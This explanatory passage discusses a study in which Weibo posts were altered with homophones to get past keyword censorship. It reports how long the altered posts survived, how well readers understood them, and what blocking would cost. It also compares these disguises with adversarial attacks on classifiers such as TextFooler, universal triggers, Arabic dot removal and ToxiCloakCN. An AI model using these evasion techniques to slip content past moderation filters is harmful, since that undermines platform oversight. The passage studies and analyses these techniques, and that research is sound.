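Altered posts were slightly more likely to appear at first, which suggests that some got past an automatic keyword check. After two days, there was no significant difference in how many published posts of either kind Weibo had censored.

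The study's best-known result is that altered posts stayed up three times as long as unchanged ones, for an average of 3.9 hours compared with 1.3. The comparison includes only posts that Weibo removed from active accounts, which were 31 of the 226 unchanged posts that disappeared after publication. Most of the others disappeared when Weibo blocked or froze the accounts, and the average might be quite different if it included them.

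In a separate test, Chinese speakers read 608 altered posts, and for 605 of them, a majority of the readers reported no difficulty. But the instructions told readers that some words had been replaced, and they identified all the original keywords only 30% of the time. Many apparently understood the general subject without recovering the exact words.

This experiment is better evidence about cause than observation alone, because it compared two versions of the same post. But its conditions were unusual, since the accounts were new and had no followers, and many posts dealt with old events. This may be why more than half of the unchanged posts survived. The results also describe one site's mixture of keyword lists and human reviewers in 2015, so they cannot show how a filter built on a current language model would respond.

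Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues also estimated what it would take for Weibo to respond. Homophones of a single censored keyword would match about 47,000 innocent posts a day. Blocking the homophones of all 422 keywords in their data would affect nearly 20 million posts a day, a fifth of the site's total. Checking the matches by hand instead would take over 15 hours of work per keyword each day. Normalising Chinese text has the same problem.

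### Changing disguises and fixed triggers

The disguises were useful on Weibo partly because they kept changing. A site can add any popular substitute to its keyword list, so the researchers' program varied its choices. A universal trigger stays the same, so a site could block it by adding it to the list.

Removing dots is closer to a universal change, since one rule applies to any Arabic text and requires no search. But the rule has little use outside the Arabic script, and homophone substitution is just as closely tied to Chinese. A single addition to the model's vocabulary also undoes much of the damage from removing dots.

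Evading a live filter also differs from attacking a model in the laboratory. TextFooler receives a classifier's confidence after every change, whereas someone posting on Weibo saw only whether the post stayed up, and risked losing the account. The post also had to get past both software and human reviewers. Laboratory results such as the modest drops in *ToxiCloakCN* therefore measure the weakness of a single model and cannot predict how long a disguised post would stay up on a real platform.
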